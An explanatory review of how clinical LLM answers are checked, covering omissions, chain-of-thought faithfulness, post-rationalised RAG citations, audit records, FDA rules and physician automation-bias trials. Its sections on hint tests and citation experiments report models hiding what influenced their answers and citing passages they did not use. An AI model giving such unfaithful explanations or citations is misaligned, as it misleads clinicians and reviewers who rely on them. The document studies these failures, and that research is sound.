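If an answer omits a true warning about a drug interaction, checking the claims it does make will not reveal the omission. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that VeriFact cannot detect omissions because it only checks statements that are in the text.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note against its transcript. They counted a sentence in the note as hallucinated if the transcript had no evidence for it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as omitted if the note left it out. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

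| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 |

The two rates have different denominators, so the counts give a better comparison. The average note had 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omissions. A perfect verifier that flagged all 191 hallucinations would still leave 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%.

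Software could look for omissions by taking each statement in the transcript and searching for it in the note. It would then have to identify which missing statements matter, since a good note leaves out most of a conversation. Whether a remark about a cough matters may depend on the rest of the consultation.

Splitting a text into facts can also cause omissions. In one experiment, Asgari and colleagues had the model extract short facts from the transcript before writing the note. Major omissions rose from 24 to 47 across 25 notes, and major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25, compared with an earlier prompt that produced the note directly. Verifiers split texts for a different purpose, but any detail they lose in splitting never reaches the judge.

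Checking claims one at a time can also miss a wrong conclusion. Suppose an answer correctly says that the apixaban patient is 82, weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine of 1.3 mg/dL, and that the label's dose for someone who meets two of the criteria is 2.5 mg twice daily. It then recommends starting that dose. Every claim is true, but if the patient has a prosthetic heart valve, the recommendation is wrong because the label does not recommend the drug for such patients.

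VeriFact would not judge the recommendation, because Chung and colleagues classify an instruction, which is neither true nor false, as an invalid statement for checking. A designer could rephrase it as the claim that 2.5 mg is the right dose for this patient. To refute that claim, the search would have to find the valve in the patient's record and the exclusion in the drug label, and the judge would have to connect the two.

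## Do the visible steps show how the answer was produced?

Only some of the visible steps show how the answer was produced. When ordinary code calculates a dose from an extracted weight, that weight affects the dose. When a language model explains its answer or cites a passage, the explanation may leave out what influenced the answer, and the passage may have had no effect on it. Reviewers can test for this by changing an input and running the system again, but they need a stored record of the original run.

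### Values the next step uses, and explanations

In the apixaban pipeline, the dosing code receives only the three extracted values, so a reviewer who sees 71 kg in the table of extracted fields knows that the code used 71 kg. The table doesn't show why the extraction model picked the 2023 note over the recent one. The model could add an explanation that it chose the most reliable weight, but the code would return the same dose without it.

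The link between a visible step and the answer is weaker when the next step is also a model. The drafting model receives the calculated dose with the question and the passages, but it may still write a different dose. A list of retrieved passages shows what the model received but not what it used.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer falls somewhere in between. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes two stages. From a question *x*, the model *M* generates a chain of thought *r*, which is text that works through the problem step by step. It then generates the answer *y*:

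$$r \sim M(\cdot \mid x), \qquad y \sim M(\cdot \mid x, r)$$

When a model reasons before answering, its reasoning is part of the input for the answer, so it can affect the answer. But the input also includes the question, and the model can answer from that without using the reasoning. The dosing code can't do this because it never receives the question. An explanation that a model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer.

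### Hints that explanations leave out

Researchers often test a model's explanations by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as that a Stanford professor favours one option. They choose an option the model did not pick without the hint and look at the cases where it switches to that option. The hint probably caused the switch, so a complete explanation would mention it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models that write out a chain of thought before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), these models often left out what had influenced them, and for some kinds of hint as few as 25% of their explanations were faithful.

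*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and 100 medical exam questions from MedQA, adding a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost none |
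| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 89% | 85% | Almost none |

Accuracy fell by at least 65 percentage points for every model. Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the others, so mentioning the hint did not prevent the mistake. Software counted the mentions by searching for set phrases and may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also very blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat it as an answer key. A less direct cue had little effect. When the correct answer to every example question was B, the models did not start to favour B.

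Clinicians can hint at the answer they expect without meaning to. A doctor might ask, "I was going to start apixaban 5 mg, is that right?" The model could agree because of the wording and then justify the dose with the label's criteria. The explanation would not show that the doctor's wording had influenced the answer.

How often models mention a hint depends on the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The paper also cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training.

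Some researchers object that omitting a hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint introduces a small bias that builds up as the model writes, in which case the written steps would have helped produce the answer even though they omit the hint. The study traces such effects by repeatedly restarting the model from different points in its reasoning. This objection to calling the whole explanation a fabrication is fair, but a reviewer who reads the explanation still doesn't learn about the hint.

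### Removing the facts an explanation names

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in an explanation mattered to the answer. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps, each with a quote from the case. The researchers blacked out one quote at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls this the closest existing test of faithful clinical reasoning, but notes that it is small and covers only multiple-choice questions.

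The 10% figure doesn't mean the other 90% of the reasons were made up. One case in the study describes a baby with repeated infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A doctor could base the diagnosis on all four findings and still reach it if one were missing.

Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues also report that removing steps improved predictions more often than it harmed them, but this compares two rates with very different denominators. ChatGPT had answered only about eight questions wrongly, so correcting a few of them produced a high rate.

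Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model named the clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers removed them from the question one at a time. Removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

Some of those changes were probably random. When the team asked each unedited question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs. OpenBioLLM was the least consistent. About 27% of its answers differed without any edit, and 28% changed after a concept was removed. For MedGemma, the figures were 4% and 23%, so the removals clearly affected its answers. The comparison is rough because the removal runs may have used different settings.

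Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed wrong answers more often than correct ones (39.8% against 21.2%), which they call a paradox. Random variation may also explain part of this difference. If models are less consistent on questions they get wrong, those answers would change more often even with nothing removed.

### Citations for answers the model already had

A model can answer from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved passage that agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They define a citation as faithful if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A post-rationalised citation can meet the first two conditions, so a reader who checks the cited passage would find nothing wrong.

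Researchers tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters trained to give cited answers, on general questions from the Natural Questions collection. For each question, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then added a few cited words from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a different passage and ran the model again. The added words gave the model no new information, so a citation to the altered passage suggested that the model was matching words rather than citing the passage it had used.

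| Passage that received the words | Share of cases in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper's headline figure of 57% is a poor estimate of how many citations are unfaithful in general. The model repeated the original statement in only 63–70% of the new answers, and the reported percentages seem to cover only those cases. The experiment also had no comparison run without the added words.

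Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that comparison, using Qwen2.5-7B and four sets of general questions. They show why the last row of the table is hard to interpret. If researchers choose passages the model already cited, all of them count as cited before any words are added. Among retrieved passages the model had not cited, the share that gained a citation ranged from 2.9% on web-based questions to 14.8% on one set based on Wikipedia. These rates are much lower than 57%, but the model and the method of choosing the words also differed.

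In one case, the model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although Ledger's article was still in its input. The citation was therefore an unreliable guide to the answer's source. This doesn't prove that the answer came from parametric knowledge, because the model may have taken it from Ledger's article and cited the wrong passage.

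The researchers also tested three models that others had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. Two had nearly the same rate as the original, and one was slightly worse. These results rule out a large improvement but not a small one, because the study could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more. In the MedAgent-R1 experiments, a similar reward nearly doubled the share of uncited or unsupported claims.

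### Changing a value and asking again

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether a value in the model's answer came from the retrieved passages. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original, they counted the claim as coming from parametric knowledge.

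In six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from knowledge stored in the model's parameters rather than from the retrieved passages. The four larger models put a citation beside 89–100% of these claims, about as often as beside claims that came from the passages. In ordinary use, a verifier can't detect that such a claim came from the model's parameters, because the original passage does support it.

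The questions were not medical, and the result depended on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B kept its own answer in 4.6% of cases when the altered year was two to five years from the original, and in 16.3% when the gap was 120 to 200 years. An implausible value can lead the model to reject the passage, so a small change makes a fairer test.

An auditor can test the apixaban answer the same way, by changing the weight threshold from 60 kg to 75 kg in a test copy of the label and rerunning the question. The 71 kg patient would then meet two criteria, so a model that uses the passage should answer 2.5 mg instead of 5 mg.

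| Edit | If the dose changes to 2.5 mg | If the dose stays at 5 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Delete section 2.1 of the label | The missing text affected the answer | The model may know the rule or have found it in another passage |
| Raise the weight threshold in the label to 75 kg | The model used the threshold in the passage | The model may have used the threshold it learned, rejected the new one or found an unedited copy |
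| Change the extracted weight from 71 kg to 58 kg | The later steps used the extracted weight | A later step ignored the weight or the calculated dose |

Deleting a passage is the weakest of these tests. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims without any passages, so deleting them would probably leave many of those answers unchanged. But when the researchers instead altered the value in the passages, the model followed the passages for 191 of the 220, so it was using them even for claims it could answer without them.

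The edit has to cover every copy of the value. In an early version of their test, Abbas and colleagues changed the passages' text but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could still reveal the original year. The unchanged titles roughly doubled the apparent rate of answers from parametric knowledge. An auditor who changes the threshold in section 2.1 also has to change it in any summary of the label that the system retrieves.

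Qwen2.5-14B also flagged the edit in about a quarter of the cases, giving the altered value, the value it had learned in training, and a warning that the source seemed wrong. A clinician would want that response to a misprinted label. Models also differ in how often they follow a wrong passage. In *ClashEval* (2024), when a model's own answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o followed the passage 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%.

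One run before the edit and one after are not enough. Suppose the unedited system answers 5 mg in 90% of runs and 2.5 mg in the rest. Even if the edit had no effect, two single runs would differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). The auditor should run both versions many times and compare the rates:

$$\text{effect} = P(2.5\text{ mg} \mid \text{edited}) - P(2.5\text{ mg} \mid \text{unedited})$$

If 2.5 mg appears in 17 of 20 edited runs and 2 of 20 unedited runs, the estimated effect of the edit is 75 percentage points. If it appears in none of 20 edited runs, the results are still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Always choosing the most likely token removes most of the randomness, but the audited system may then behave differently from the one clinicians use.

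The simplest test is to change the extracted weight to 58 kg, for which the code must return 2.5 mg. If the draft still gives 5 mg, the drafting model did not use the code's result. A change to 2.5 mg shows that the system uses the weight it extracts, but that weight could still be wrong.

An auditor can also replace the model's written reasoning with a version that contains an error. *RFEval* (2026) counts the model as faithful if it follows the error to a wrong answer, or if it points out the error and corrects it. The model is not counted as faithful if it corrects the error silently, since its answer then no longer follows from the reasoning shown.

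A changed answer is also ambiguous in medical models that read both images and text. Basu (2026) points out in *Position, Not Provenance* that the model may have used the content of the new reasoning or merely deferred to text that looked authoritative.

Even a clear result applies only to the edited run. When the passage agrees with what the model learned in training, as it usually does in ordinary use, the model could have produced the same answer from either.

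### What an audit record must hold

None of these tests is possible unless the system has stored what went into the original answer. An audit record for the apixaban question would need at least the following:

| Item | Example | What a reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The clinician's exact words, with the time | Whether the wording suggested a dose |
| Corpus version | The April 2025 label and the notes available that day | Whether a newer source existed |
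| Passage identifiers | Every passage found, removed or given to the model | Whether the search or the filter lost the recent note |
| Prompts | The full instructions for each model step | Whether an instruction encouraged the error |
| Model version | The exact release and its settings | Whether a rerun uses the same model |
| Intermediate outputs | 71 kg, dated 12 March 2023; one criterion met; 5 mg | Which step introduced the old weight |
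| Clinician edits | The dose changed to 2.5 mg, by whom and when | What the clinician accepted or corrected |

Zhao, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, add that a system's behaviour depends on how it splits documents, which embedding model it uses and how it searches and re-ranks. The record should include those settings too. It should also keep the text of each passage, or a link to a version that can't change, because an identifier is of little use once someone edits the page it points to.

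A record this complete contains much of the patient's chart. Hospitals can reduce the privacy risk by storing links to notes instead of copies, limiting who can open the record, and deleting it after a set period. But if they delete a note or let its link break, nobody can reconstruct the answer.

Removing identifying details makes the record safer to share with outside researchers, but it can remove evidence a reviewer needs. If someone strips the dates from the apixaban record, a reviewer can no longer see that the 71 kg weight was three and a half years old. Moving every date for a patient by the same number of days hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them. Of the 49 studies in Zhao and colleagues' review that used real patient data, 33 described removing identifying details. The others may have done so without reporting it.

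A provider can update a commercial model without changing the name customers use, so an auditor who reruns a question months later may be testing a different model. The auditor should first rerun the unedited question several times. If the stored answer no longer appears, comparing runs of the edited and unedited questions shows how the current model behaves and may not explain the stored answer.

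If a provider offers fixed versions, a hospital can request one and record its exact name. It can also repeat a set of test questions every week to detect unannounced changes. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers, as in the colonoscopy study, can keep an old version as long as it needs to. The provider of a commercial model may withdraw an old version, leaving the hospital with only the stored outputs.

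### How few studies test each layer

An audit record lets developers test the search separately from the answer, but most published studies don't test the two separately. Zhao and colleagues' August 2026 scoping review covers 157 medical RAG studies published between January 2024 and mid-May 2026.

| What the study evaluated | Number of studies | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| The search results, separately from the answer | 47 | 29.9% |
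| Whether the retrieved evidence supported the output | 41 | 26.1% |
| Support for individual claims, sentences or citations | 22 | 14.0% |
| Whether sources were genuine and supported the text beside them | 12 | 7.6% |
| How the system handled conflicting evidence | 9 | 5.7% |

The categories overlap, so a single study can count in several rows. The other 110 studies judged the finished answers or gave examples, without evaluating the search separately. The Yale evaluation is unusual in that experts judged the search, the selection of passages and the answers in turn.

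The review uses "faithfulness" to mean support and has no separate category for tests of whether a model used the passages it cited. So its counts can't show how many medical studies ran tests like those of Wallat or Abbas and their colleagues.

Graph-based systems retrieve connected facts, such as a drug linked to the conditions it treats, and designers often promote them as easier to trace. Studies evaluated these intermediate outputs for 11 of the 27 graph-based systems in the review. Zhao and colleagues also found that 17 of the 157 studies tested a system with its intended users or in a clinical workflow, and only three monitored one in routine use.

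## Do clinicians catch errors when they can check?

Clinicians often miss errors in a model's advice, even when they have taken a course on judging its output and can consult other references. In a randomised trial, deliberate errors in ChatGPT's suggestions lowered the share of cases that physicians diagnosed correctly from about 90% to 76%. Clinicians' ability to check advice also matters legally in the United States, where some software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if they can do so.

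### What US law expects

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and support or give recommendations to health professionals rather than patients. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that nobody relies primarily on the software to treat a patient. Software that fails any of these criteria remains a device under FDA oversight, which can include review before sale.

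FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, lists what developers should disclose to make independent review possible. The list is not binding, and developers may make such review possible in other ways. The right-hand column below applies the list to a fictional apixaban tool.

| What FDA recommends disclosing | What the apixaban tool could disclose |
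|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | Dosing in nonvalvular atrial fibrillation, for prescribers, not for emergencies |
| The inputs, how to obtain them and how good they must be | Age, weight and creatinine, with a limit on how old each value may be |
| How the software reaches a recommendation, the data behind it and the results of clinical testing | The label's rule and its revision date, and how often the software extracted the right values in tests |
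| Facts about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | 71 kg in 2023 and 58 kg in a recent note; no information about heart valves |

In one of FDA's examples, software uses the daily step count of a patient with lung disease and shows the date of the measurement along with the number. The apixaban answer did not include a date for the patient's weight. FDA also wants developers to show sources prominently and keep them current. For instance, software that warns of drug interactions should link directly to an up-to-date source such as the drug's label.

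Under FDA's recommendations, only the facts about the patient have to appear in the software's output. Developers can put the rest of this information in the labelling, which a busy clinician may not open. The agency also warns against information overload and advises developers to start with the facts that matter most to the decision.

FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind a recommendation so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. The developer of a RAG system can list the documents the system searches, but usually can't describe everything the underlying model learned in training.

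FDA's criterion concerns what the software is meant to let users do. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it sets no minimum share of errors that users must catch. A tool could therefore meet the criterion as written even if few clinicians ever opened its sources.

### Decisions that cannot wait

In FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not meet the review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis for the advice. The agency bases this view on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong. FDA says urgency increases this bias, which can lead to errors of commission, such as following bad advice, and errors of omission, such as failing to act because no prompt appeared.

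Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis is a medical device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the agency treats it as a device that needs oversight.

Most decisions fall between those examples. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. The 2026 revision moved the issue from the criterion about recommendations to the one about independent review, but Covington thinks FDA's overall approach didn't change. An article in the National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could cover many areas of health care.

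A prescriber choosing an apixaban dose in a clinic can wait while a nurse weighs the patient, but a doctor who has to reverse the drug during a serious bleed has no time for that. The same chatbot may answer questions from both, and FDA has published no threshold in minutes or hours that separates urgent uses from non-urgent ones.

Professional rules also make the clinician responsible for checking. Ashoo quotes a 2024 Federation of State Medical Boards policy that holds physicians accountable for any harm from their use of AI. In the policy, the Federation accepts that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system reached its recommendation.

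### A trial with deliberate errors

The best direct evidence on whether physicians catch wrong advice comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026. Between June and August 2025, the researchers recruited 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

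Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. They could consult conventional references and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the physicians had access to the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three patients.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
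|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The reasoning score was the trial's main outcome. Three physicians graded the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which advice the participant had seen. The widely quoted figures of 90% and 76% are for the leading diagnosis, a secondary outcome.

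Both figures average over all six patients, so they understate what happened when the advice was wrong. Suppose the physicians who saw errors did as well as the others on the three patients with sound advice. Their accuracy *x* on the three patients with bad advice then follows from

$$\frac{90.5 + x}{2} = 76.1, \qquad x = 61.7.$$

On this rough estimate, an error in the advice lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 29 percentage points. They would still have reached the right diagnosis in six out of ten cases where the advice contained an error, so they did not simply copy it.

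About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw its answers. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, and they did so equally often for every patient, the 29-point overall drop would mean a drop of about 41 points among them (29 ÷ 0.7).

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the result. The physicians had an average of twelve and a half minutes per patient. In an earlier American trial (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*), physicians typically spent about nine minutes on a case, although the cases differed.

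Every physician in the trial had taken a 20-hour course in AI, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The trial therefore can't support Ashoo's conclusion that training made no difference to automation bias. The course did not prevent the bias, but untrained physicians might have done even worse.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians would be better off without a tool that is sometimes wrong. Errors appeared in half of the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If only one case in 20 contained such an error, a 29-point drop in those cases would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 points, and good advice in the other 19 could easily make up for it. But rare errors may be harder to catch, because a long run of correct answers gives a physician little reason to look for one.

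Rejecting everything a tool suggests would not solve the problem, because clinicians would avoid all of its errors but get no benefit from it. In the NOHARM experiment, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 often left out good recommendations the model had given them.

### Harmful advice and missed warnings

Physicians may do worse when the advice is deliberately misleading. *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* (Hudes) describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read neurological intensive care cases with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful option, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time on the targeted questions, compared with 2.0% when the advice wasn't steered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation.

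About half of the targeted decisions were not harmful, so many physicians must have avoided the harmful option without realising that anyone had tampered with the advice. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and deliberate steering is a harder test than a model's ordinary mistakes. The findings are most relevant to systems whose documents or instructions an outsider could alter.

Doctors also miss errors in summaries of a patient's own record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that human review failed to catch specific AI errors before emergency discharge papers reached patients. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify for the exemption include a function that helps clinicians assemble discharge papers. A reviewer has to compare such a document with a record that may contain hundreds of notes, and a plausible sentence doesn't indicate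 which note to check.

Users' satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring errors. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a preprint about a generative AI tool built into a hospital's record system. Doctors found the tool easy to use, although it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patients' records. Doctors can judge convenience within minutes, but they would have to read the ignored records to find out what the tool had missed.

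### Explanations and the order of display

Misleading explanations may harm readers' judgment more than correct ones help it, even though developers often add explanations so that readers will notice faulty reasoning. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation.

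These were novices with little knowledge to test an explanation against, and more experienced clinicians should do better. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, likewise distinguishes physicians, who tend to use an explanation to check their own thinking, from laypeople and less experienced clinicians, who are more likely to adopt it as their own.

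The physicians lost some of that advantage when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement. They deferred to it more, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. A system could therefore ask for the clinician's view before revealing its own. For the apixaban patient, a prescriber would enter a dose and the weight it was based on, and the software would then show where its answer differed.

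Asking clinicians for their own answer first also takes away much of the tool's convenience. A clinician who has already worked out the dose gets a second opinion, which may well be worth having but saves no time. An emergency physician who asks about a rare disease because she has no view yet gains little from answering first. This approach makes most sense when clinicians can already make the decision themselves and an error would be serious.

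### What a full check costs

Ashoo asks why a physician would use AI at all if checking the answer means redoing the work. To check a recommendation, the physician may have to read the studies, look for evidence against it and reach an independent conclusion, which is roughly what they would have done without the tool.

The argument depends on how long each check takes. Let *T* be the time the question would take without the tool, *r* the time to read the answer, *n* the number of claims to check and *c* the time for each. The time saved is

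$$s = T - r - nc.$$

Suppose a clinician needs 15 minutes to research a question, while the tool's answer takes one minute to read. The answer contains eight claims, and each takes two and a half minutes to check, about what clinicians needed per label in the VeriFact study. Reading and checking the answer then takes 21 minutes, six more than researching the question without the tool.

If each claim has a quote beside it that the clinician can compare in 20 seconds, the total falls to under four minutes and the tool saves more than eleven. This assumes the quotes are complete, but models often quote only part of the evidence for a claim. If three of the eight quotes are incomplete and the clinician has to open the sources, the total rises to about eleven minutes and the saving falls to less than four.

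Trials that timed physicians have not found large time savings from using language models, even without a full check of the models' answers. In the study by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 seconds for those with conventional resources only, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* reports a later trial on decisions about treatment and further tests. Researchers randomly assigned 92 practising physicians to use either GPT-4 with conventional resources or conventional resources alone. The physicians with GPT-4 spent more time on the cases and made safer decisions, according to *Better Together*, a hospital's account of the results (Mitchell, 2025).

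Physicians may have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions or considering options they would otherwise have missed. The difference matters for Ashoo's objection, because a physician may gladly spend two more minutes on a case if the model's output includes a useful option. A tool that improves decisions can be worth having even if it saves no time, but a hospital that bought it to shorten appointments would be disappointed.

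Both trials used GPT-4, which is now very old, so a current model might give faster or more useful answers.

### Making the check cheaper

Clinicians don't have to check every claim with the same care, because many are familiar and some make no difference to the patient. In the apixaban answer, the patient's weight affects the dose, but the advice about taking the drug with food doesn't. A display that puts the decisive facts first, as FDA recommends, would direct the clinician to check the weight in the few minutes available.

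Showing how the software matched the patient's facts to the guideline's criteria also makes a check faster. The FDA suggests doing this because it helps clinicians understand the recommendation. For apixaban, a three-row table would be enough. The prescriber could read it in seconds and easily spot a missing or old value.

The table also has to show values that count against the answer, such as the weight of 58 kg. Otherwise, an exact quote from the 2023 clinic note would only make the wrong dose more convincing.

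Automatic flags can narrow the search further by marking the claims that a verifier could not confirm, but frequent false alarms create new problems. Clinicians may also assume that unflagged claims are safe, which would lead to the errors of omission that FDA describes. Flags save time only if clinicians read unflagged text less carefully, which makes them less likely to notice an error the verifier missed.

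A fair test of these displays would give clinicians answers with known errors and vary only how they see the evidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* uses this kind of design to test a different feature. The researchers had 72 AI-trained physicians evaluate six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw a two-part cue meant to help physicians match their scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice.

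The same method could compare links with quotes, or an ordinary summary with one that highlights the relevant parts of the record. Researchers would need to record how many errors participants caught, how long each case took, and how often participants opened a source. If physicians reached the same diagnoses with quotes as with links but finished in half the time, a study that measured only accuracy would miss the improvement.

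### When the system withholds its advice

To keep clinicians from following wrong advice, a system could hide advice it classifies as unreliable. Researchers have usually evaluated this approach, called selective prediction, with simulations, which assume that clinicians who are shown no advice decide as they would without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. Their AI predicted diagnoses from X-rays, laboratory results and other patient data, and was not a language model.

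The participants decided how to treat patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Its common causes include pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have several of them or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Several physicians reviewed the records of 45 real patients, and the researchers based the correct answers on those reviews.

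Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model had made at least one potentially harmful prediction. One group of clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other group, the software replaced the potentially harmful ones with the message "the model defers to you" but still showed the model's predictions for the patient's other possible diagnoses.

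The table covers only the diagnoses with potentially harmful predictions. The researchers estimated each column separately, so the figures don't combine exactly.

| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without needing it | Needed treatment but didn't get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| All predictions, including wrong ones | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

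Wrong AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Withholding those predictions recovered five of those points, and accuracy was then not statistically significantly different from accuracy without AI. Unnecessary treatment also fell back to about its level without AI.

Withholding the software's prediction did not reduce missed treatments. Clinicians missed 31 of every 100 needed treatments without AI and 42 when the software withheld its prediction, almost the same as when it showed a wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition, so patients could fare worse even if overall accuracy improves.

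The clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease. Before starting, they had to confirm they understood that the message could appear whether or not the model had predicted the condition, but they may not have kept this in mind. Another possible explanation is that the predictions still on display made those diagnoses come to mind more easily. For example, if the model rates heart failure as likely and defers on pneumonia, a clinician may treat the heart failure but forget to prescribe antibiotics.

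Experience with such tools may reduce the problem. The rate of missed treatment was 13 points higher with withheld predictions than without AI among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice, but only two points higher among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for statistical significance, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians, so experience may not be the cause.

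The experiment tested withholding under unusually favorable conditions. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect system, whereas a real verifier would let some wrong advice through. The setting was also artificial, since participants completed an online survey and may have been less careful than with real patients.

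A system that uses a language model can decline the whole question, or it can remove one doubtful sentence and present the rest. Removing a warning about ketoconazole from an otherwise complete answer on apixaban could be particularly risky, because the remaining text would give the prescriber no reason to think about interactions. Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians missed more treatments even when they knew that a prediction was missing.

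A more specific message might work better than a general refusal. For example, if the model asked the prescriber to confirm the apixaban patient's weight, the prescriber would know what information was missing and how to get it. Researchers would still have to test such messages on clinicians, because the participants in this study also received a clear explanation of what it meant when the model gave no answer.
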